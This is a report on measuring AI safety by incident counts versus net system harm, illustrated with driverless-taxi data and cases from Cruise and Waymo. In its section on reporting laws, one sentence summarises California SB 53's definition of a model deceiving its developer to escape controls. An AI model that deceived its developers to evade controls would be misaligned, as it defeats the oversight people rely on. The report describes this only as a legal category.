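# Measuring AI safety by net system harm or by AI-attributed incidents

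## Two ways to count the harm an AI system does

There are two common ways to judge the safety of an AI system that takes over work people used to do. One is to count AI-attributed incidents, which are harmful events recorded because an AI system was involved, whether or not it caused them. The other is to estimate net system harm, which is the total harm in a domain with the AI in use minus the total there would have been without it. A domain is any field of activity, such as driving in one city or cancer screening in one country.

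A driverless taxi that injures a cyclist adds one to the incident count. Its effect on net system harm is much less obvious, because it depends on how often human drivers would have injured someone on the same journeys, whether people would have made those journeys without driverless taxis, and how the taxis' presence changes the way everyone else drives.

British law requires a judgement of both the vehicle and the whole road system. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles for approving self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety in Great Britain to be better with them "than it would otherwise be". An examiner can test a vehicle against the first aim by watching it drive, but testing the second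 requires an estimate of how safe the roads would be without such vehicles.

### Incidents, severity, exposure and rates

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly in how close a link they require between the AI and the harm. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) includes any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It classifies near misses separately, as hazards. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), written for a Georgetown University research centre, is stricter and counts only harm that would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. If a truck runs into the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light, a reporting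 rule based on involvement would count the crash as an incident, but Hoffmann and Frase's test would probably exclude it.

The counterfactual in their test is narrow. It covers whether this particular injury would have happened without the AI, but not whether a person doing the same job would have injured somebody else.

Severity is how bad a harm is. Raw incident counts ignore it, so a bruised elbow and a death each count as one incident. The OECD paper separates out "serious" incidents, such as deaths, for this reason. The US standards agency's risk framework, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences are. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, the US federal reporting order counted a driverless car that scraped its underside entering a parking lot as having crashed, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less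 often than people* (2026), a study by an insurer-funded American road-safety institute.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For a taxi fleet it is usually miles driven, and for a screening programme it is patients screened. Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate, so 15 crashes in 15 million miles is one crash per million miles. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains why the count alone is hard to interpret. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or reporting or detection may have improved.

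Driving has a natural unit of exposure, but many other activities do not. Santoro lists three candidates for AI in hospitals: each output a model generates, each clinical decision that a model's recommendation informs, and each patient encounter in which a model is running in the background. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries yield very different rates depending on the unit.

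Mengesha and colleagues give an example in which incident reports, total harm and the rate of harm changed differently. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support about it. A public incident database held two reports of such failures for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. The estimated number of conversations with these failures rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. But the total number of conversations in which Americans sought this support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. These figures are rough because the calculation extends OpenAI's published numbers to every other company's chatbot, and the researchers rate their own confidence as medium. Even so, someone who saw only the incident reports would have concluded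 that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous to talk to, when each conversation was probably becoming safer.

A falling rate compares the AI only with its own past performance. It doesn't show where these people would otherwise have turned, or whether they would have fared better there. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that a full analysis has to subtract the harm an AI avoids by displacing other causes of harm.

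### The accounting identity

That subtraction needs a counterfactual baseline: an account of what would have happened without the AI. For a driverless taxi ride, the baseline might be the same passenger in a taxi with a human driver. (Philosophers often define harm to a single person by the same kind of comparison, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes: a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it.)

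Displaced harm is the harm people would have caused doing the work the AI now does, such as the crashes a tired cab driver would have had on the night shift that a robotaxi now covers. Induced behaviour change is a change in what people do because the AI exists. For example, someone might take a robotaxi to a bar they would otherwise have skipped, or a driver might stop watching the road because the car steers itself.

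The system boundary determines whose harm counts, where, and over what period. If it includes only the passengers of a driverless taxi, an injured cyclist is not counted. Some harm does not centre on a single event. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, assign harm that "exists only in aggregate" to a systemic layer, along with effects on labour, markets and institutions. A slow rise in traffic across a city belongs in that layer because no single crash report would contain it.

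With a boundary in place, the bookkeeping is short. Without the AI, total harm has two parts: harm in the activity the AI would have replaced, and harm in everything else people do in the domain. With the AI, the total is the harm in the AI's own activity plus the harm in what people still do themselves. Subtract one total from the other and three terms remain:

net change = A − B + C

A is the harm from activity the AI now performs, including new activity. B is displaced harm. C is the change in harm from activity people still perform themselves, which can be negative, for instance if human drivers slow down behind a cautious robot.

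An incident count includes only A. If two human drivers crashed because one was impatiently overtaking a slow robotaxi, hardly anyone would file it as an AI incident, because no AI was in the collision. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" could in principle stretch to cover such a crash.

An invented example shows how much the other two terms can matter. Suppose people in some city drive 100 million miles a year and have 4 injury crashes per million miles, or 400 a year. An AI then takes over 10 million of those miles and adds 5 million miles of trips nobody would have made before. It has 1 injury crash per million miles, so A is 15. B is 40, the number of crashes people would have had on the 10 million miles they gave up. People still drive the other 90 million miles, where they used to have 360 crashes. The net effect then depends on whether that remaining driving gets worse.

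| Injury crashes per year | Remaining human driving 2% riskier | Remaining human driving 10% riskier |
|---|---|---|
| A: the AI's own driving | 15 | 15 |
| B: displaced harm | 40 | 40 |
| C: change in remaining human driving | +7.2 | +36 |
| Net change (A − B + C) | −17.8 | +11 |
| What an incident count shows | 15 | 15 |

In the right-hand column, the city has more injuries than before, even though the AI is four times safer per mile than the people it replaced. Injuries would break even if the other drivers became about 7% worse. People still do most of the driving, so a small change across their 90 million miles can outweigh a large improvement across the AI's 10 million. The numbers are made up and are not evidence that robotaxis make other drivers 10% worse. However, one respondent to a British government consultation feared that people would drive more aggressively around vehicles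 they found too timid.

The net change also depends on how many of the AI's miles replaced human driving and how many were new. If nobody else changed their habits, there would be 45 fewer crashes (15 − 60) if all 15 million miles had replaced human driving, and 15 more if every mile were new. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) argues that the robotaxi company Waymo's cars can serve as a safety tool for cities only if they replace private car trips on a large scale, and that the company has offered no proof that they do.

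The identity also shows a weakness in the British scheme. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, argues that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will improve road safety overall. This is reasonable to expect, but it doesn't follow from the standard alone. A standard for each vehicle limits the crash rate inside A, but it doesn't limit C or the number of new miles the vehicles add.

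### Estimating what nobody can observe

A can be counted, but B and C have to be estimated because they depend on what would have happened in different circumstances. There are four main ways to estimate them.

The most direct method is a randomised trial. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells officials to consider this option first. Because AI is delivered as software, an evaluator can often randomly choose who gets it, who gets it first, or who is encouraged to use it. The two groups should then differ on average only in the AI, so a difference in outcomes measures its effect. The main weakness is that serious harm is rare. At the invented rates above, a trial with a million miles in each group would have, on average, about four injury crashes in one group and one in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. The system may also change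 during the study, as the guidance warns. A trial that randomises individuals can also miss part of C, since drivers in the comparison group share their streets with the AI cars and may be reacting to them too. Randomising whole cities would address this but leave very few cities to compare.

When analysts cannot run a trial, they often use a matched benchmark as the baseline. This is a measured human rate of harm, adjusted to resemble the AI's working conditions. Most of the evidence on driverless cars is of this type, including the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The result depends on what the analyst matches and how completely people report their own failures. *Do Time of Day and Day of Week Matter*, a study that Waymo published, found that human drivers who drove in the same places and at the same hours as the driverless fleet would have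 crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times those of drivers overall. An adjustment of that size can determine whether the AI appears to increase or reduce net harm. Suppose that in the invented city the 10 million miles that changed hands were on riskier streets, with 6 crashes per million miles rather than 4. B is then 60, and the remaining human driving accounts for 340 crashes. Even if that driving becomes 10% riskier, the net change is 15 − 60 + 34, or 11 fewer crashes, compared with 11 more in the table.

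Reporting differences can distort the comparison in the other direction and, if uncorrected, make human drivers look safer than they are. IIHS estimates that around half of crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, while companies running driverless cars have strong reasons to report everything.

Evaluators also have to choose which human drivers to compare the AI with. The Department for Transport points out that "average drivers" include the distracted and the drunk, and its draft principles ask for comparison with people who are neither. That makes sense as a standard of conduct but not as a measure of net system harm, because some of the journeys an AI takes over would have had drunk or distracted drivers. Any benchmark also supplies only a rate, which cannot be used to work out how many miles the AI replaced or what happened to everyone else's driving.

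A before-and-after comparison avoids that last problem by measuring the total. If injuries in a city fall after the AI arrives, the fall already includes A, B and C. But it also includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as a new speed limit, a wet winter or a change in how the police record crashes. Evaluators can compare the trend with that of a similar place without the AI, a method known as difference-in-differences, or with a "synthetic" twin of the city built from historical data. Both methods help only to the extent that the city would have followed the same trend as its comparison without the AI. Even then, small effects are hard to detect, because chance alone will typically move a yearly count of 400 crashes by about 20 in either direction, which is more than the net change in either column of the table. The Department for Transport gives a related reason for setting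 no numerical safety target, which is that early deployments in Britain will be too small to support statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term.

The last method is to model the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and taking the difference. This kind of model can estimate harms that have not happened yet, which no other method does. But its estimates are only as reliable as its inputs, and Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative priors. Even the no-AI baseline is uncertain. They take global cybercrime damage to be about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas the losses reported to the FBI for 2024 came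 to $16.6 billion.

A model can also supply the baseline for a single event. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had stepped out from behind a parked SUV. Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to the company's model a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An incident count includes this as one injury crash, while Waymo's comparison treats it as evidence of a safety benefit. The comparison appears to assume that the human would have arrived at the same speed, so the 14 mph baseline does not hold if a careful driver would already have slowed down. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that the federal road-safety regulator planned to investigate whether the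 car had shown appropriate caution near the school.

All four methods require something to compare the AI with. NIST observes that human baselines are hard to systematise because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently. The UK guidance adds that where an AI makes an entirely new activity possible, it may be unclear what baseline information is relevant, if any.

### The question in dispute

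The disagreement is over which measure to use in decisions such as whether to license or withdraw a system. An incident has a date, a victim and usually a company that has to answer for it. But the same count of 15 incidents can occur in a city with about 18 fewer injury crashes and in a city with 11 more. Net system harm distinguishes the two cities, but estimating it requires a baseline that nobody can observe and that often depends on data from the company whose product is being judged. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo because Waymo volunteers its mileage, which the other companies in the federal data do not. How far should an uncertain estimate of the right quantity override a firmer count of part of it, and is the answer the same for a taxi, a cancer screen and a software agent?

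## Incident reports: what they record, miss and reveal

A count of AI-attributed incidents depends on someone's judgment about which events to include, although it looks more factual than an estimate of net harm. Volunteers, company lawyers and regulators all make these judgments, under quite different rules.

### How an event becomes a record

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive that draws mainly on news coverage. Anyone can submit an article, and an editor then decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there was a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system was involved, whether the system helped to cause the event, whether harm followed or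 nearly followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. Editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Multiple articles about the same event count as one incident. Each entry records what the sources allege, and editors don't try to establish whether it is true.

Fewer incidents count under the stricter Georgetown definition from the previous section. In a sample of the entries that Georgetown researchers assessed, 21 of the 28 transport incidents met it, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

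The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the database's existing entries and adds no events of its own. A language model reads about 1,600 entries and labels each by risk, cause and severity, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Dependable severity ratings would help correct counts that treat a bruise and a death alike. In a check described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final, negotiated ratings at least that well. With only ten incidents the figures are rough, but better software alone probably won't make the ratings dependable when experts reading the same reports disagree this much.

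The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, legally requires 106 named manufacturers and operators to report automated-vehicle crashes under its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current triggers. A company must report a crash on a public road within five days if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and at least one of these happened: someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For fully self-driving vehicles, the list also includes a vehicle being towed away.

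Companies file a separate monthly report for less serious self-driving vehicle crashes that damage property. A crash is included if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the self-driving vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck something. If another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and leaves a small dent, the company usually doesn't have to report it.

These triggers don't depend on fault or proof. A customer complaint or news story is enough to start the time limit for reporting, even if the company disputes it. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving self-driving vehicles, many too minor for a police report, and another 3,700 involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

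Article 73 of the EU AI Act leaves more to the company's judgement. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many used in hiring and medicine. The provider must report a "serious incident", meaning one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty begins when the provider establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The provider normally has at most 15 days to report after learning of the incident, and less time for deaths and infrastructure failures. A provider that sincerely doubts that its system caused the incident has grounds for not reporting it, which NHTSA's order was written to avoid.

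California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful AI models and has a much higher threshold. Its "critical safety incidents" are harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury that results from tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it; and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception can count even if it harms no one, but not if a test was designed to elicit it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the European nor the Californian law requires anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders will still depend largely on the news.

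### Why counts rise, and what never enters them

Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that news reports capture only a fraction of the harm people experience. That fraction may also be changing.

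Press coverage can also draw on the database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on the database's blog saying that deepfake-enabled fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale, attributing the finding to a "study".

The same researchers compared the database with a better record, California's collision reports for autonomous vehicles. The state requires companies testing these vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never gained more than four autonomous-vehicle incidents in a month, while the state logged as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting the series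 by up to six months in either direction to allow for slow reporting produced no statistically significant match.

Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by miles driven. The monthly count was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They interpreted this as growth in driving offsetting a lower incident rate. That is plausible, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The incident count also comes from news reports and tracks real collisions poorly, so it is weak evidence about safety even when adjusted for mileage.

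Duplicates and summaries can also distort incident counts. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor as well as the AI Incident Database. The monitor returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. But a single entry can also represent thousands of events if it summarises a company's statement about all its users.

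Mandatory reporting solves some of this but creates other distortions. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that hears about them only from customers. The manufacturer with better data can therefore look less safe. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the amended order for no longer requiring some reports while doing little about companies that under-report.

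The order also collects no mileage. NHTSA rejected requests to add miles driven, describing the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Santoro treats driving as the one AI field where the denominator problem is largely absent, partly because of NHTSA's mandatory reporting, but those reports cover only crashes. Anyone who wants a crash rate has to get the mileage from California's filings or from a company willing to publish it.

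Outside driving, there is often no data on how much AI is used. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, because neither employers nor vendors have to disclose it. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues resorted to counting the stars programmers had given eight popular tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure interest among programmers and may have little to do with how many fake videos people make or see.

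Even complete reporting with perfect denominators would leave out the harm that AI prevents. No one writes an article about a pedestrian whom a robotaxi avoided. Reporting rules add to this omission. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which counts as near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. NHTSA likewise declined to require reports of near misses or "successful automated interventions", saying that they would add to companies' burden. These rules are sensible for finding faults, but they mean that no amount of incident data can supply B, the displaced harm in the accounting identity.

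Slow or diffuse harm is missing for another reason: it rarely has a specific date, so editors have no event to enter. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) mentions, for example, companion chatbots that damage people's relationships and students who rely too heavily on AI.

### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

A single incident can still reveal much that a total would hide. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as an impact on the car's side, and the car began to pull over to the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

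The next month Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that made the cars stay put after a crash of this sort. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the human crash rate in the previous section's invented city, 4 injury crashes per million miles, people would have 40 to 400 injury crashes over that distance, so one more would barely change the average. Engineers found the fault because they could reconstruct what the car's sensors had detected and how its software had responded in that one crash.

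Dividing the blame for the crash is harder than recording it in a database. The human driver caused the first collision and left. A human taxi driver in the robotaxi's place might well have hit the woman a second time, so it would be unfair to attribute all her injuries to the AI. But Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an attentive human would have realised that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. On that view, the AI added the injuries from the dragging to whatever harm the earlier impacts had done. An incident count does not separate these harms, because it records the whole crash, including the first driver's part, as one event involving an AI.

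When Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash, they showed or tried to show a video of it but did not point out the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine under a deal that deferred prosecution.

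General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved the technology into its driver-assistance work. Abraham and colleagues attribute Cruise's exit to the crash, while General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension made both problems worse, since Cruise lost its main market while Waymo continued to grow.

None of the penalties depended on whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers on average. The regulators needed to know whether they could trust what the company told them, and a low crash rate would not have helped much, particularly if Cruise had supplied the figures.

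The case also illustrates a conflict between learning and accountability in the design of reporting systems. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that systems rarely try to serve both purposes, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer what went wrong. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may also need separate channels for learning and accountability. A voluntary channel might have brought Cruise's engineers forward sooner, but it could not have replaced the compulsory one, since the omission was an offence only because the company had a duty to report.

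### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo driving around a bus stopped this way, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year. The district said that in one case a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

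Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, after it had already updated their software. But at least five of the 19 passes came after the company had told the district about changes meant to solve the problem, and more passes followed the recall. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened an inquiry. Its preliminary report on one pass that month described a different failure. The car had stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

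No car touched anybody, so none of these events met the federal order's definition of a crash. Video and a school district's count brought them to light. A crash rate would also have missed them. Suppose, for illustration, that one illegal pass in 200 ends with an injured child. Twenty passes would then cause a tenth of an injury on average, and most likely none. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That could be accurate even if every car in the fleet had the same dangerous flaw around buses.

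Plenty of human drivers pass school buses illegally, so the Austin figures don't show that Waymo's cars were worse than the people they replaced. That comparison would require the number of stopped buses each group met. But regulators had good reason to demand a repair without waiting for it. The children at risk were identifiable, the correct behaviour was not in dispute, and a successful fix would improve thousands of cars at once. Uncorrected, the fault would also cause more violations as the fleet grew.

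*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that collecting incident information does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. In Austin, for example, the first reports quickly led Waymo to update its software, and the repair would have looked like a success if the district had stopped counting after the recall. Later reports showed that the update was not enough, and it took an investigation of an individual event to find that a human had given the car the wrong answer.

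### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. This was the collision from the previous section, for which Waymo calculated that an attentive human would have done worse. It was morning drop-off, and other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA's investigation covers the car's caution, how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, and what this one did after the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board also began an investigation.

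Waymo put the impact speed at under 6 mph, compared with about 14 mph in its model of a human driver. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

But both figures depend on the cars' initial speeds. Under steady braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If Waymo's car braked steadily from 17 mph to 6 mph, the same braking would have stopped it in time from just under 16 mph. The modeled human driver, braking equally hard from the same point, would have stopped in time from a little under 10 mph, or from somewhat faster because a slower driver covers less distance before reacting. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and they assume the child's position is fixed. They still suggest that the robotaxi might have avoided the collision by driving one or two miles per hour slower, and that a human who had slowed right down for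 the school might not have hit the child.

Waymo's calculation can be correct about reflexes without answering NHTSA's question about caution, because it starts when the child became a hazard and NHTSA's question concerns the seconds before. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash also compared the car with an attentive human, and there the comparison counted against the AI. The result in both cases depends heavily on the moment chosen, since Cruise's car did worst after the impact and Waymo's did best just before it. If investigators conclude that 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour, Waymo can change how its whole fleet approaches schools, even if its cars already react faster than people.

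## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its public safety page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of these miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. A crash counts if anyone involved reported an injury, however slight, regardless of who was at fault.

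At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes. At 3.77 per million miles, average human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance, so Waymo had 841 fewer, a reduction of 82%. In the accounting identity, the 182 crashes are A, the harm from the AI's own driving. The 1,023 crashes are an estimate of B, the displaced harm, but only if people would otherwise have driven all those miles. The comparison doesn't include C, the change in everyone else's driving.

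The percentage has been steady. Three months earlier, with just over 220 million miles of data, Waymo (2026) also put the reduction at 82%.

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but about 553 of the 1,023 expected crashes, because its human benchmark is high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. An error in that benchmark would therefore change the overall result substantially.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a reduction of 55. Those figures imply 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. Because the count is so small, the estimate is imprecise. A standard 95% interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo lists a case as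 unknown until it obtains the police report, and includes the crash only if the report rates the injury as incapacitating or fatal.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human benchmark starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates, and each step in calculating it changes the result of the comparison. Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), set out the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* and applied it to the company's first 56.7 million rider-only miles.

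To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo first takes human crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. A national average would include rural highways and small towns that no robotaxi serves.

The second adjustment is to reweight the human crash rate by where the robotaxis drive. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5, the rate the same people would average on the fleet's mix of streets. Waymo does this with map cells of about half a square mile. When it introduced the adjustment, using data to July 2024, the injury benchmark rose 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million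 miles, according to release notes from Waymo (2025).

The benchmark has no matching adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is probably too low for any fleet that does an unusually large share of its driving then.

The third step corrects for under-reporting. Police records contain only about 68% of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate, so dividing the recorded number by 0.68 raises the benchmark by about 47%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it cannot easily put a margin of error on the national estimate.

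Removing the second and third steps shows roughly how much they contribute. The figures below are approximate because they apply the 29% from 2024 to the 2026 benchmark.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without reweighting by place | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the under-reporting correction | 2.57 | 74% |
| With neither | 1.99 | 66% |

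Both adjustments are reasonable, and both favour Waymo. Even without them, its cars had about a third as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. Crashes that set off an airbag provide a partial check, because Waymo does not adjust for under-reporting of them. The reduction in those crashes is also 82%.

In the fourth step, Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes for human drivers. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with somebody has the same record as either of them, but it would look twice as dangerous next to their combined rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because a crash involves nearly two vehicles on average.

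Counting crashed vehicles also suits an estimate of net system harm, as long as the fleet is small. Removing one human driver from the road prevents every crash that driver would have been in, including those with other people. But in a city where most cars were robotaxis, two of them would often be in the same crash, and this method would count it twice.

Waymo's safety comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was parked in a proper space. Police records don't list untouched cars as crashed vehicles, and they treat parked cars as fixed objects, so including these cases would hold Waymo to a stricter standard than human drivers. When there is contact, the comparison can include an injury that Waymo's car had little to do with. In one case, a rider fell off a minibike, which then tumbled into a Waymo car's lane and hit the car. Waymo's federal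 report listed no injuries from the collision, but its safety comparison includes the crash because the rider was hurt in the same sequence of events.

The rule about contact is fair for comparing rates, but it leaves out crashes a robotaxi causes between other drivers, and those crashes belong in C.

A different objection is that Waymo's cars are fairly new, while the human benchmark includes old cars with worse brakes and fewer safety features. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study that addressed this with liability insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with all human-driven cars, Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Compared only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 90% fewer. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap. (There is no comparable public record for professional drivers, whom a robotaxi may be more likely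 to replace.)

### The IIHS count

The 68% reduction that IIHS announced in July 2026 comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which used Waymo's mileage and the companies' federal crash reports. To account for the difference in reporting, the study removed robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of raising the human figure to include unreported crashes.

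Three researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 separate incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, involved a car that a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm striking a car. They excluded two more because the descriptions were too thin to judge. All three read the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They accepted any answer that two of them shared and discussed the other cases.

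Eighty incidents were judged reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, together 22% of the total. The 159 included 89 crashes of Waymo cars, 64 of them in driverless operation. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their driverless crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate ratio was 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes, the ratio was about 0.19, based on 14 Waymo crashes.

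The interval accounts for chance but not for the researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable, and that judgement could move the result further. They were confident that 25 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes were reportable, but they also counted the doubtful ones. This was a cautious choice, because counting only the 25 would make Waymo's crash rate 88% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

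However, a check in the same paper suggests that the 68% reduction is less conservative than it looks. Federal records mentioned police involvement in 68% of the incidents that the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those they judged too minor. Teoh and colleagues took this as a sign that their method was conservative. But there were so many minor incidents that 16% of them is about 92. These percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their crashes involved the police, and the reduction is 59%. This probably overstates Waymo's rate, because police involvement does not always produce a crash report.

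The results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

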